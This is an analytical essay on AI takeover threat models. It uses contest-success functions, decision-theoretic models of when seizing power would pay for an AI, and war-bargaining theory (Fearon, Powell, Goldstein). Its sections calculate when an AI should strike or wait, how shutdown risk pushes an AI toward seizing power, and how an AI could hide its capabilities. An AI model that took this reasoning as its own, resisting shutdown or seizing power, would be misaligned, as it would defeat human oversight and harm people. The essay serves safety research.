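Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers a match at a slow time limit, with 90 minutes per player and 30 seconds added per move. In 31 of the games, Leela started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. It scored 71%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 155 rating points. Leela was therefore playing at about 2321 without the rook, the level of a strong master.

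The human players' thinking time made a large difference. In blitz games with three minutes per player and two seconds added per move, Leela gave the same handicap to grandmasters from the world's top 50 and performed at a rating of 2909. The project estimates that the extra time is worth about 600 rating points, or odds of roughly 32 to 1. It also estimates that at the slow time limit, an International Master rated around 2400 would break even with Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated around 2600 would break even at knight odds.

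In a later challenge, Leela gave up its queen for a knight, and the organisers offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. The organisers then allowed one extra second per move. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day.

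A large enough handicap removes the advantage. One reader of the online post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* played Leela when it had no bishops or knights, and won on about the ninth attempt. The reader explained that superior search helps much less when there are few moves to search. Leela also depends on its opponents making mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in these games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension.

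Several differences between chess and a contest for power limit what we can infer from this. Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Leela can win back its missing material through ordinary play, but an AI can't acquire a government's legal powers by playing a game well. Leela's odds bots had also played more than a million games by December 2025, which gave their developers far more feedback than an AI could get about seizing power over people. Human players must face Leela alone and can't refuse to play, call for help or change the rules. The bots ran on a grandmaster's home computers, and he could have ended any game by switching them off.

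In another respect, chess may understate the value of skill. The real world offers many more possible moves, and if the reader's explanation is right, a better planner gains the most where there are the most options.

### Five contests in a row

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose AI starts with a fifth of the human side's effective strength, and its relative strength doubles before each later contest. Over five contests, the ratio A/H is then 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent and that people permanently lose control if they lose any one contest.

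| Contest | A/H | Humans win this one, m = 1 | Humans have won all so far, m = 1 | Humans win this one, m = 3 | Humans have won all so far, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 83% | 83% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 71% | 60% | 94% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 56% | 33% | 66% | 62% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 38% | 13% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 24% | 3% | 3% | 0.4% |

People are the stronger side in each of the first three contests. With m = 1 they have only a 33% chance of winning all three, because the weaker side often wins by luck. With m = 3 that chance is 62%. Once AI is stronger, greater decisiveness (a higher m) works against people, and their chance of winning all five contests is 0.4% with m = 3, compared with 3% with m = 1.

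Repeated contests are dangerous for people even if the capability gap never widens. If A/H stayed at 0.2 and m were 1, people would have only a 16% chance of winning ten contests in a row, compared with 92% if m were 3. The result depends heavily on the number of contests, and the theory has no rule for counting them. A year of attempted intrusions into one company's computers could count as one contest or as thousands. Most of these attempts would also have far less at stake than control of humanity's future.

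The series assumes that every contest takes place. A system that expected its chances to improve might skip the early attempts, and people who saw the table might try to force a contest early.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table keeps the same five ratios and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Humans keep control, m = 1 | Humans keep control, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original series | 3% | 0.4% |
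| The same luck applies in every contest | 24% | 3% |
| All five ratios are half as large or twice as large, with equal odds | 6% | 6% |
| People can recover from one loss | 22% | 14% |
| Each human win makes the human side 10% stronger | 5% | 2% |
| Each human win makes the human side 50% stronger | 20% | 67% |

Multiplying the chances together assumes that the contests are independent, but the same unknown facts may decide several of them, such as whether a certain kind of monitoring works. In the extreme case, a single random draw decides all five contests. If people win the fifth and hardest contest, they also win the four easier ones, so their chance of winning all five equals their chance of winning the last. This assumption raises people's chance of winning all five, but it also raises AI's, from 1% to 17% when m = 1.

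Outcomes are also correlated if we don't know how strong AI is. In the table's third row, AI is equally likely to be half as strong or twice as strong as in the original series. The average chance of human success rises because people do fairly well if AI is weak and only slightly worse than in the original series if it is strong. Early results are then evidence of how strong AI is. With m = 3, three human wins in a row would raise the probability that AI is on the weaker path from 50% to 88%. This inference fails if AI systems are hiding what they can do.

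### Recoverable losses

Many defeats would fall well short of permanent disempowerment. A company might restore its data from backups after an AI deleted it, or voters might throw out a government that an AI had helped to elect. In war, Hirshleifer's refuges also make defeat less final, because an army that can retreat to one can fight again.

If people can recover fully from one loss but not from two, their chance of keeping control rises to 22% at m = 1 and 14% at m = 3. The improvement is large partly because people can now lose the last contest, the one they are most likely to lose, and still keep control if they won the others. The assumption that a loss leaves the balance of strength unchanged is optimistic. The calculation also stops after five contests, and in a longer series with the ratio still doubling, a second loss would soon follow. Recovery then gives people more time, which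 helps only if they use it to slow the growth of A/H or to strengthen their own side.

### Warning shots

A failed attempt may prompt people to do this. Researchers use the term "warning shot" for an early, limited incident that alerts people to a danger. In the model, each AI defeat can increase H. If every human win makes the human side 50% stronger, A/H rises to only 0.63 by the fifth contest instead of 3.2. With m = 3, this raises the human chance of winning all five from 0.4% to 67%. If each win adds only 10%, the chance is 2%. The size of this increase affects the result more than any other assumption in the table, so anyone whose forecast relies on warning shots needs a reason to expect a strong response.

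The measured contests don't give a clear answer. Xiong recovered from a losing first day and said earlier practice against the engine at full queen odds had helped him. The coached debaters barely improved, despite detailed feedback on every past conversation. People would presumably gain more from a warning if they could respond by restricting AI's access or speed, as the experimenters did in the persuasion study. They also have to notice the attempt. Users of the covert chatbot noticed something only slightly, and they kept using it about as much as everyone else during the study.

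AI systems or their operators can also learn from failures. If both sides grow 50% stronger after each attempt, people gain no relative advantage, because the ratio of strengths is the same as if neither side had learned.

### When winners grow stronger

Winning one contest may bring resources for the next. In the model in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), the winner takes the combined resources of both sides, so a loser that had staked everything would have nothing left to fight with. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, argues more generally that success makes further success easier, and that one side is likely to end up dominant unless decisiveness is fairly low.

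The five contests show the same pattern if the winner of each one, whichever side it is, becomes 50% stronger relative to the loser. With m = 3, people who win the first contest have a 68% chance of winning the other four. If they lose the first but survive, that chance is 6%. With m = 1, the figures are 24% and 7%, so a single early result matters less when luck plays a larger part. Under this assumption, people gain the most from effort in the early contests, when they are still the favourites and the danger is hardest to take seriously.

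How much a winner gains depends on what the contest was about. Control of a data centre would help in almost any later contest, whereas influence over opinion may fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that won people over this way would have little advantage left by the next contest, unless it had already used its influence to get something more lasting, such as a signed contract or the right to spend money.

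## When seizing power would pay for an AI

An AI that compares outcomes would try to seize power only if it expected to do better that way than by leaving people in charge. Its decision therefore depends on what it would gain by succeeding, what it would lose by failing, and how well it could do with people still in charge.

### What goes into the decision

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) lists what must be true before an AI would rationally try to take over the world. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must consider a takeover as one of them. It must also care about some result in the world over a period long enough to seize power and then use it. For example, an AI that cares only about fetching coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

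Even then, the AI must prefer its best takeover plan to its best alternative. Five things decide this in Carlsmith's framework:

- how satisfied the AI would be with its best alternative
- how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad it would find a failed attempt

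In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith applies the framework to an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has even odds of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her choice depends not only on how useful the money is, but also on how much she likes her present life, would enjoy the money in hiding, minds stealing, and fears getting caught.

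Carlsmith argues that the classic argument for AI takeover risk, made by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, avoids most of this comparison by assuming that AI could take over very easily and by many routes. An AI that is almost certain to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure, and with many routes available, it can probably find one that its scruples don't rule out. It then needs only a slight preference for being in control to have a reason to take over.

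Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is assigned to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that it does, a takeover could raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points, so even a 1% chance that people would respond by destroying the paperclip would make the attempt a mistake.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over easily if capabilities rose very fast. But he points out that it would emerge among many slightly weaker AI systems, some of them helping to guard it. He thinks it is harder to avoid a less extreme situation, in which people stay in charge only because they manage to restrict what AI systems can do, or because the systems choose not to seize power.

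### A model of the choice

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on the decision. An AI earns a reward r in every period in which it operates. It values a reward one period away at β times the same reward now, where β is below 1. In each period there is a probability s that people shut it down, after which it earns nothing. It can seize power at a one-time cost C, which removes the risk of shutdown for good. The two options are then worth:

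cooperating = r / (1 − β(1 − s))

seizing power = βr / (1 − β) − C

With β = 0.99 and s = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50r and seizing power is worth 99r − C. The AI does better by seizing power if C is below about 49r, so it would sacrifice up to about 49 periods of reward to be safe from shutdown.

A less patient AI would accept a much lower cost, at most 3.7r with β = 0.9 and s = 0.1. With β = 0.5, it would refuse a takeover with no added cost even if it otherwise had a 50% chance of being shut down each period, because it would lose the current period's reward during the takeover and cares too little about later ones.

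In this model, the AI earns the same r per period before and after a takeover, so all it gains from power is security. If there were no risk of shutdown, it would have no reason to seize power. The model leaves out one of Carlsmith's five factors, the value of what the AI could do once in control. If a takeover doubled the AI's reward, it would be worth 198r − C, compared with 100r for cooperating with no risk of shutdown, and people could not remove the incentive just by promising never to switch the AI off.

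Saklakov considers only two kinds of AI. A misaligned one gives no weight to the harm a takeover would do to people, and an aligned one gives it so much weight that C is effectively infinite. Intermediate values of α are easy to add. Suppose a fully aligned AI would count the harm from a takeover as a loss of 200r. An AI with α = 0.25 would count it as 50r, which is just enough to deter it in the main example. If that AI found a bloodless method that did a tenth of the harm, it would count the harm as only 5r, which would probably not deter it.

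Saklakov also claims that almost every misaligned AI would have an incentive to avoid shutdown. He relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who counted the ways of assigning rewards to an agent's possible states. As in Tarsney's example of the four outcomes, under most of these assignments the agent does better by keeping its options open than by being shut down, since shutdown is a single state with no exit. Thorstad objects with an imaginary place called Dreamland. It is a large network of states where an agent can only do harmless things like counting sheep, and it can never leave. By the theorem's count, most agents would choose to go there. If real AIs behaved like this, people could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated AI would instead regard Dreamland as little better than shutdown, then counting states doesn't tell us much about what it would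 do.

Thorstad's objection weakens the claim about most possible goals, but it doesn't change the calculation for an AI that receives reward only while it is running.

### When the attempt could fail

Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds. To relax this, let w be the chance of success, let failure be worth nothing, and let the AI pay C either way. With β = 0.99 and s = 0.01, an attempt now pays only if

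w > (50r + C) / 99r

Even a costless attempt needs a chance of success above about 51%. If C is 20r, it needs 71%.

The risk of shutdown has a large effect on these thresholds. The table keeps β at 0.99.

| Risk of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | w needed if C = 0 | w needed if C = 20r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91r | 92% | Never pays |
| 1% | 50r | 51% | 71% |
| 5% | 17r | 17% | 37% |
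| 10% | 9r | 9% | 29% |

Often shutting down AI systems as a precaution could thus make them more willing to risk trying to seize power. This happens only if cooperative systems also risk being shut down. If people shut down only the systems they catch misbehaving, an AI faces little risk of shutdown (a low s) when it cooperates, and it still loses everything if it tries to seize power and fails.

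An AI might also consider failure worse than getting nothing. If it cares about some result in the world, it might expect people to respond to a failed attempt by training its successors to oppose that result. If it counted this as a loss of 50r, the chance of success it needed would rise from 51% to 67%, even if the attempt itself used up no resources.

### Striking now or later

In Saklakov's model, the chance of success and the cost never change, so an AI that would gain from seizing power should do it at once. He notes that the analysis would be more complex if the AI grew more capable over time. If the capability gap is widening, the AI might do better to wait.

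Suppose an attempt is free and would succeed with probability w1 now or w2 in the next period. By then people may have shut the AI down, and it values a later success slightly less. If we ignore the reward it earns while waiting, waiting pays if

w2 / w1 > 1 / (β(1 − s))

With β = 0.99 and s = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.02. An AI with a 50% chance of success would wait if it expected the chance to rise above 51% in the next period.

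The risk s can include replacement by a newer model or retraining. Retraining counts because, as Tarsney explains, an AI that wants more paperclips should expect fewer of them if someone changes its goals. Suppose each period is a month and the AI has even odds of being replaced within a year. Then s is about 5.6%, and waiting is worthwhile only if w grows by more than 7% a month. The same risk lowers the value of cooperating to about 15r, so the AI would prefer a costless attempt with a 16% chance of success to never trying. It would have much less reason to hurry if it expected its successor to share its goals.

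The rule exaggerates the case for striking early when s is low, because it leaves out the reward earned while waiting, which then matters a lot. At w1 = 0.6 and s = 0.01, counting that reward lowers the growth needed to justify waiting from 2% per period to 0.3%. At s = 0.2, the growth needed falls only from 26% to 24%. So a secure AI with improving prospects should nearly always wait, and early attempts are most likely from systems that expect to lose their chance soon.

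In the previous example, with m = 1, AI's chances of winning the five contests were 17%, 29%, 44%, 62% and 76%. An AI with s = 0.01 would skip the first three, and also the fourth if the fifth were only a few periods away. People would then get no warning shots from the contests they were most likely to win.

### Fear on both sides

People can also act first. Saklakov describes a game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. He gives the payoffs only in words, so the numbers below are illustrative. Each cell lists the payoff to people first and the payoff to the AI second.

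| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | 10, 50 | −100, 40 |
| People strike first | 4, 0 | −20, 10 |

The AI's payoffs roughly follow the earlier model. Cooperation gives it 50. A successful takeover is worth 99, so attempting one has an expected value of about 40 if the chance of success is 40%, and about 10 if people are already trying to shut the AI down and the chance is 10%.

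Peace is stable if each side expects it, because neither gains by attacking. Conflict is also stable, even though both sides would prefer peace, because a side that expects an attack gains nothing by holding back. The AI should fight if it thinks people are more likely than not to strike. People should strike if they put the chance that the AI will fight above 7%, because they would lose so much if they trusted it and it fought. If they put the chance at 10% and the AI knows this, the AI should expect a strike and fight.

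Saklakov argues that peace cannot be stable if the AI would gain by attacking people who trust it. If it would lose, peace is possible, but only if people know that it would lose. He warns that an advanced system's incentives may be too complex to calculate in practice, so people might shut down a well-aligned AI because they couldn't confirm that it was safe.

The game probably makes conflict look more likely than it is, because it gives people only two choices. They could also limit the AI's access or monitor it more closely, which would reduce its chance of winning while keeping some of its benefits. The two sides could negotiate, although a shifting balance of power makes agreements harder to keep.

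### Whether trade would beat war

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that an AI would benefit from seizing power, even if it could. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* (2024), he compares two strategies for an AI that wants paperclips. It could try to take over the world and steal everyone's property, or it could work within a system of trade and law, get rich, and buy paperclips. War destroys resources and might end in defeat. Economists who study war generally conclude that rational parties do better by compromising, even if they don't care about each other.

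Barnett adds that human weakness makes people easier to defeat but also less of a threat, so an AI has less to gain by defeating them. A takeover could therefore be easy and still not benefit the AI enough to justify it. He also expects many competing AI systems rather than a single bloc, so an AI that attacked would face resistance from other AIs. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thought one might be considerably more likely in the very long run.

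One reply to Barnett's outline of his argument was that the gains from winning could far exceed the losses from fighting. An AI that could build structures to capture most of the Sun's energy might not mind if a war on Earth set it back by 50 years. In the model, if victory multiplied the AI's reward by ten, an attempt without such losses would be worthwhile with a 5% chance of success instead of 51%. The size of the gain depends on the AI's goals, because a thousand times the resources need not mean a thousand times the reward. It also depends on the AI's patience. A 50-year delay removes about 40% of the prize's value if β is 0.99 per year, but only 5% if β is 0.999.

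Another reply was that even weak people remain dangerous as long as they can build new AI systems with different goals. People with no army but plenty of chips could create a serious rival. This answers Barnett's point about human weakness well, but it gives the AI a reason to control chip factories and data centres, a much more limited aim than controlling everyone.

Another critic argued that any advantage might be temporary, because people might soon use powerful AI to learn how to build aligned systems that are equally capable. A misaligned AI would then have to use its lead quickly. Under the timing rule, w would be about to fall, so the AI should act at once unless the reward for waiting was large. The critic added that a large transfer of power is hard to negotiate in a short time, and that a surprise attack is hard to combine with negotiation.

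Barnett objected that this treats misaligned AIs as one group, but he agreed that the problem was real and found the argument much stronger than the usual ones for expecting a sudden, violent takeover. He proposed giving AI systems legal rights and making institutions flexible enough to include them, so that they would have less reason to revolt. The success of this plan would depend partly on who could enforce those rights. If AI systems expected governments to confiscate what they earned, lawful trade would be worth less to them.

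A reader of Carlsmith's framework expected a misaligned AI's values to overlap so little with ours that it would place almost no value on any outcome people would accept. If so, the left side of Barnett's comparison is close to zero, and even a poor chance of victory looks attractive to the AI. Barnett would presumably reply that the AI could still buy what it values, such as paperclips, from people who don't share its values. The disagreement is largely about how much people would let such an AI buy.

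### The argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. He argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and his case has four premises:

1. It will be possible by 2100 to build AI that is capable of disempowering humanity.
2. If it is possible, competition and poor coordination will lead someone to build it.
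3. Alignment is difficult and many groups may build powerful AI, so some of it will be misaligned.
4. Disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so such AI will try to do it.

If an AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries, Dung concludes, it will succeed.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader complained that "disempowerment" could mean that people receive less than 1% of the world's income but live well, or that they suffer something far worse. Dung accepted that he could have been clearer and said he mainly meant extinction or perpetual oppression. This narrower meaning makes his fourth premise harder to defend, because an AI could satisfy many goals by acquiring most of the world's wealth while leaving people alive and comfortable.

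The reader also objected that the reasoning behind the fourth premise would wrongly predict that most people try to seize power. Most people have goals they could pursue better if they controlled everyone else, yet few of them try to. Dung replied that a sufficiently powerful person who cared nothing for others probably would try. He conceded that the outcome is hard to predict if an AI cares somewhat about people, or if many agents that don't act together share the power.

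Thorstad's bank-robbery objection also applies to the fourth premise. In the main example, a secure takeover would be worth 99r before subtracting any losses from the takeover itself, but an AI would attempt one only if its expected gain, after allowing for those losses and the chance of failure, exceeded the 50r from cooperating.

Dung's last step also needs more support if "capable" means only that an AI has some chance of success. He could reply that there may be many attempts before 2100. If 20 independent attempts each had a 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 88%. In the model, however, an AI facing a 1% risk of shutdown per period would not make even a free attempt with a 10% chance of success, though an AI facing a 10% risk would.

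## Bargaining while the balance of power shifts

An AI with a good chance of seizing power could benefit without trying to seize it, because people might offer it concessions to avoid a conflict. Whether the two sides reach a deal depends on what each expects from a conflict and whether each can trust the other to keep the deal as AI grows stronger.

### Why there is usually a deal to make

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from a puzzle. Fighting destroys things both sides want, so before any war there should be some agreement both would prefer to it. He imagines two people who can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with even odds of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

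In a contest with AI, let the disputed resources be worth 1, let w be the AI side's chance of prevailing, and let d be the fraction that fighting destroys. War is then worth w(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − w)(1 − d) to humans. These are the disagreement points, meaning what each side would have if bargaining failed. The AI accepts any share x of at least w(1 − d). Humans accept x if the remainder, 1 − x, is at least (1 − w)(1 − d), so x can be at most 1 − (1 − w)(1 − d), which equals w(1 − d) + d. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, is therefore

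w(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ w(1 − d) + d

The bargaining range has width d, whatever the AI's chance of winning, w. With d = 0.1, an AI with a 20% chance of winning would get between 18% and 28% of the resources, and one with an 80% chance would get between 72% and 82%. A stronger AI can demand more, but its strength alone gives it no more reason to fight.

The result assumes that the sides can divide the resources finely and that neither likes to gamble. An AI might not fit the second assumption. Suppose its project needs 80% of the resources and anything less is useless to it. If w is 0.5 and d is 0.1, people would give up at most 55% to avoid a war, so no fixed split works. The two sides could still hold a lottery for all the resources, with odds slightly in the AI's favour, and both would do better than by fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have allocated construction contracts this way.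 But as Robert Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem*, the loser may refuse to accept the result, in which case the real obstacle is a lack of trust.

### Disagreement about who would win

With d = 0.1, if the AI puts its chance of winning at 50% and people put the AI's chance at 30%, the AI will demand at least 45% of the resources and people will offer at most 37%. The bargaining range disappears once the AI's estimate exceeds the human estimate by about 11 percentage points.

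Fearon argues that two sides can end up at war because each has reasons to hide or distort what it knows. Ignorance by itself is a poor explanation, because they could compare what they know. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would face the same difficulty, because it could prove its strength only by revealing the flaw, which people would then fix.

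In their survey *Causes of War* (2024), Baliga and Sjöström report the stronger result that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if each side's military strength is private information. Strong parties must get more than weak ones, so weak parties will pretend to be strong unless doing so risks war. If only the costs of fighting are private, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, and both sides will accept it. By this reasoning, it is more important for people to know how capable an AI is than how much it would mind a fight.

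### A promise that nobody can believe

Deals can also fail when both sides have complete information. In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a deal to conflict, but the deal fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.

Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1. The AI's chance of winning a war is w1 = 0.2 in the first round and w2 in the second. A war in the first round destroys a tenth of the resources in both rounds, and the winner keeps the rest. If humans attack in the first round, they can expect to get resources worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44.

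If they keep the peace, the most the AI can offer in the first round is everything, which is worth 1. In the second round it will demand as much as it can without making humans fight, and leave them 0.9(1 − w2). Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9(1 − w2)

to humans, which is less than 1.44 once w2 is above about 0.51. Humans then gain by attacking in the first round, even if the AI offers them everything it has.

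At w2 = 0.8, for example, humans can expect at most 1.18 from peace. If they took all of the first round and half of the second, they would get 1.5 and the AI 0.5, and both would be better off than after a war, which gives the AI only 0.36. But humans know from the start that the AI can insist on 82% of the second round when it comes.

This kind of attack, made by a side that expects to grow weaker, is called a preventive attack. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and that it need not fear an attack by the rival.

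The next table shows how high the AI's chance of winning in the second round must be before humans gain by attacking in the first.

| AI's chance now | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 53% | Never |
| 20% | 51% | 83% | Never |
| 40% | 91% | Never | Never |

People would be most tempted to launch a preventive attack while AI is still weak and they expect to lose little in a fight. But they may lose a lot even then if a factory, a hospital or a power company depends on the AI they want to remove, because they would also lose the work it does.

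Powell's general rule is that war follows when power shifts by more in one round than peace would save. The exact threshold depends on who gets those savings. In his model the declining side makes the offers and keeps the savings, which would raise the threshold in the two-round example from 0.51 to 0.62. The number of rounds matters even more. If the rounds go on indefinitely and both sides are very patient, handing over everything in one round is worth almost nothing compared with all the later rounds. A lasting jump in power of just over 11 points then leads to war at d = 0.1, even if humans make the offers.

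Powell traces the danger of surprise attacks to the same cause, because a side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose the AI would win 30% of the time if it struck first and 10% if humans did. It would hold back only if it got at least 27% of the resources, but humans would offer at most 19%, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is enough on its own to start many wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then.

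### How fast is too fast

A shift in power that causes war if it happens at once may not cause war if it takes decades. Suppose the rounds are years and go on indefinitely, each side values next year's resources at 0.9 times this year's, d is 0.1, and the AI makes the demands. If the AI's chance of winning jumps from 20% to 60% in one year, humans do better by attacking before the jump. If it rises by two percentage points a year for twenty years, the AI can prevent war by leaving humans at least about 88% of the resources in the first year, falling to 54% in the last year of the rise, and 36% every year after that. Humans lose a little bargaining power each year they wait, and the AI can make up for that loss out of the same year's resources.

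If the AI starts at 20%, the fastest rise it can compensate humans for is about 3.5 points in a year. Dividing the year into monthly steps doesn't help, since the limit is then about 3.3 points a year. Smaller steps keep the peace only if the whole rise takes longer. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) similarly finds that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. If AI's growth accelerates, people might keep making deals for years and then attack just before the fastest growth.

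Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies shifts in power caused by the concessions themselves. In his model, two states bargain over territory, and whoever holds more of it is more likely to win the next war. Fearon proves that the weaker state will give up territory rather than fight, even though each loss leads to further demands, provided that its chance of winning changes smoothly with the territory it holds. Each time, the stronger state demands as much as it can without making war worthwhile for the weaker one.

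In his simplest case, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. If an AI made the demands, humans lost the equivalent of one year's resources by fighting, and each year counted 0.9 times as much as the year before, the AI could take another percentage point of the territory each year. Starting from 20%, it would hold all the territory after 80 years, and bargaining would have prevented war throughout because humans would never have gained by fighting.

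Where the process ends depends on how decisive contests are, which m measures. One of Fearon's formulas is the contest success function, with each side's share of territory as its strength. If m is below 1, the two sides tend to settle near an even division. If m is above 1, the side that starts well behind keeps losing territory until it has little or nothing left. An m above 1 would therefore favour people as long as they hold most of the resources, but Fearon's model has no outside growth, and AI would also be getting stronger for other reasons.

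Peace can fail in this model if one small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when a state gains the far side of a mountain range. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed fraction d of the resources, a jump is certain to cause war only if it is large, about 11 percentage points when d = 0.1.

### Goldstein's case that AI and humans would fight

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that reason strategically, have roughly human-level power, and have goals that conflict with ours. His preprint mistakenly puts the upper end of the bargaining range at (1 − w)(1 − d), which is the share humans would keep rather than the largest share they would give the AI, but his argument doesn't depend on this. He accepts that both sides would usually prefer a deal, but argues that the common causes of bargaining failure would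 be especially strong in this case.

He begins by arguing that AI's strength is hard to judge. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over networks and data, with no earlier wars to learn from, and biological weapons would not harm machines. People can't see how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems often behave unexpectedly in new settings.

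These are good reasons for uncertainty, but Goldstein recognises that both sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. He therefore adds that AI and humans may reason differently, that humans may be overconfident, and that each side may bluff. The suggestion that they reason differently doesn't fit well with his assumption that both sides act rationally. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate.

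Overconfidence seems the more serious danger. At d = 0.1, people who are sure they would win will offer an AI at most 10% of the resources, but an AI whose true chance of winning is 20% will want at least 18%. Bluffing is also more complicated than in an ordinary dispute, because a growing AI benefits both from looking strong now and from making people believe it won't be much stronger later.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, it sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and it may come to improve itself. Predictable improvement is the least worrying, since steady growth gives the two sides time to adjust. Sudden new abilities would be more dangerous, but only if they changed w, the AI's odds of winning. A model that suddenly learns arithmetic scores much higher on a test, but w may hardly change. Rapid self-improvement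 would fit his argument best, but whether it will happen is disputed. People also gain from better AI if it works for them, so w could rise much more slowly than capability.

Some disputes are about power itself, such as Goldstein's examples of whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep an off switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because any limited permission allows a limited shift in power. Fearon's later model suggests otherwise, since limited shifts are the kind that bargainers can handle. For example, people could let an AI improve a little each year and watch the results.

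An off-switch is harder to divide, because it either works or doesn't. Suppose that in the two-round example, accepting one would cut the AI's chance of winning in the second round to 10%, making the AI the declining side. If people offer it everything in the first round, accepting is worth 1.09 to it, and fighting at once is worth 1.8 times its present chance of winning. It should accept the switch if that chance is below about 61%, and otherwise fight. Over a longer future, a single round of concessions would do less to persuade the AI, so people would do well to settle the matter while AI is weak.

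### Limits on a war

Goldstein's last cause of war, missing focal points, is more about how a war would spread than how it would start. A focal point is an obvious place to stop, such as a river, or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. He models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if the other does. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

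Fearon points out that two sides could solve a stag hunt by talking if coordination were their only problem. Language models learn from human writing, so they would presumably recognise the same stopping places that people do. The lack of hostages is a more serious difficulty. Human enemies can often rely on each side having cities and civilians that the other could harm, but an AI may have neither, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. If people have nothing comparable to threaten, the AI may gain by attacking cities even if both sides understand where the line is.

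This argument is also in tension with the rest of Goldstein's case. A war without limits would destroy more, and a larger d widens the bargaining range. In the table above, increasing d from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the threshold for a preventive attack on an AI with a 20% chance of winning from 51% to 83%. A lack of focal points could therefore make war more destructive but less likely, if both sides foresaw the damage.

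Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and he compares much stronger ones to people stepping on anthills, who have no need to bargain. The formula still gives a range for much stronger systems, but a tiny one. At w = 0.99 and d = 0.01, humans could get between 1% and 2% of the resources, and the trouble of negotiating might outweigh what the AI saved by avoiding war. The restriction is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about rapid growth. If AI went from weak to overwhelming in a few months, there would be little time for the kind of war he describes. The motive for preventive war would be strongest just before that growth, when many people might not yet regard AI as a rival.

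### Goldstein's remedies

Each cause of war suggests a remedy. Goldstein proposes reducing information failures through better tests of military capabilities, research on how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI that analyses evidence as people do. These would help people and AI agree about the current balance of power. But they could also reveal that AI was about to become much stronger, giving people a new reason to attack.

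He proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI from improving AI, to counter power shifts. The model supports this remedy best, and the AI could gain from it too. In the two-round example, an AI that will reach w2 = 0.8 provokes an attack and can expect 0.36. If it could credibly stop at 0.5, humans would accept peace and it would get about 0.55. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give up sources of its new strength for the same reason. But a cap must hold for every developer, and limits on chips alone would not stop better software from raising w.

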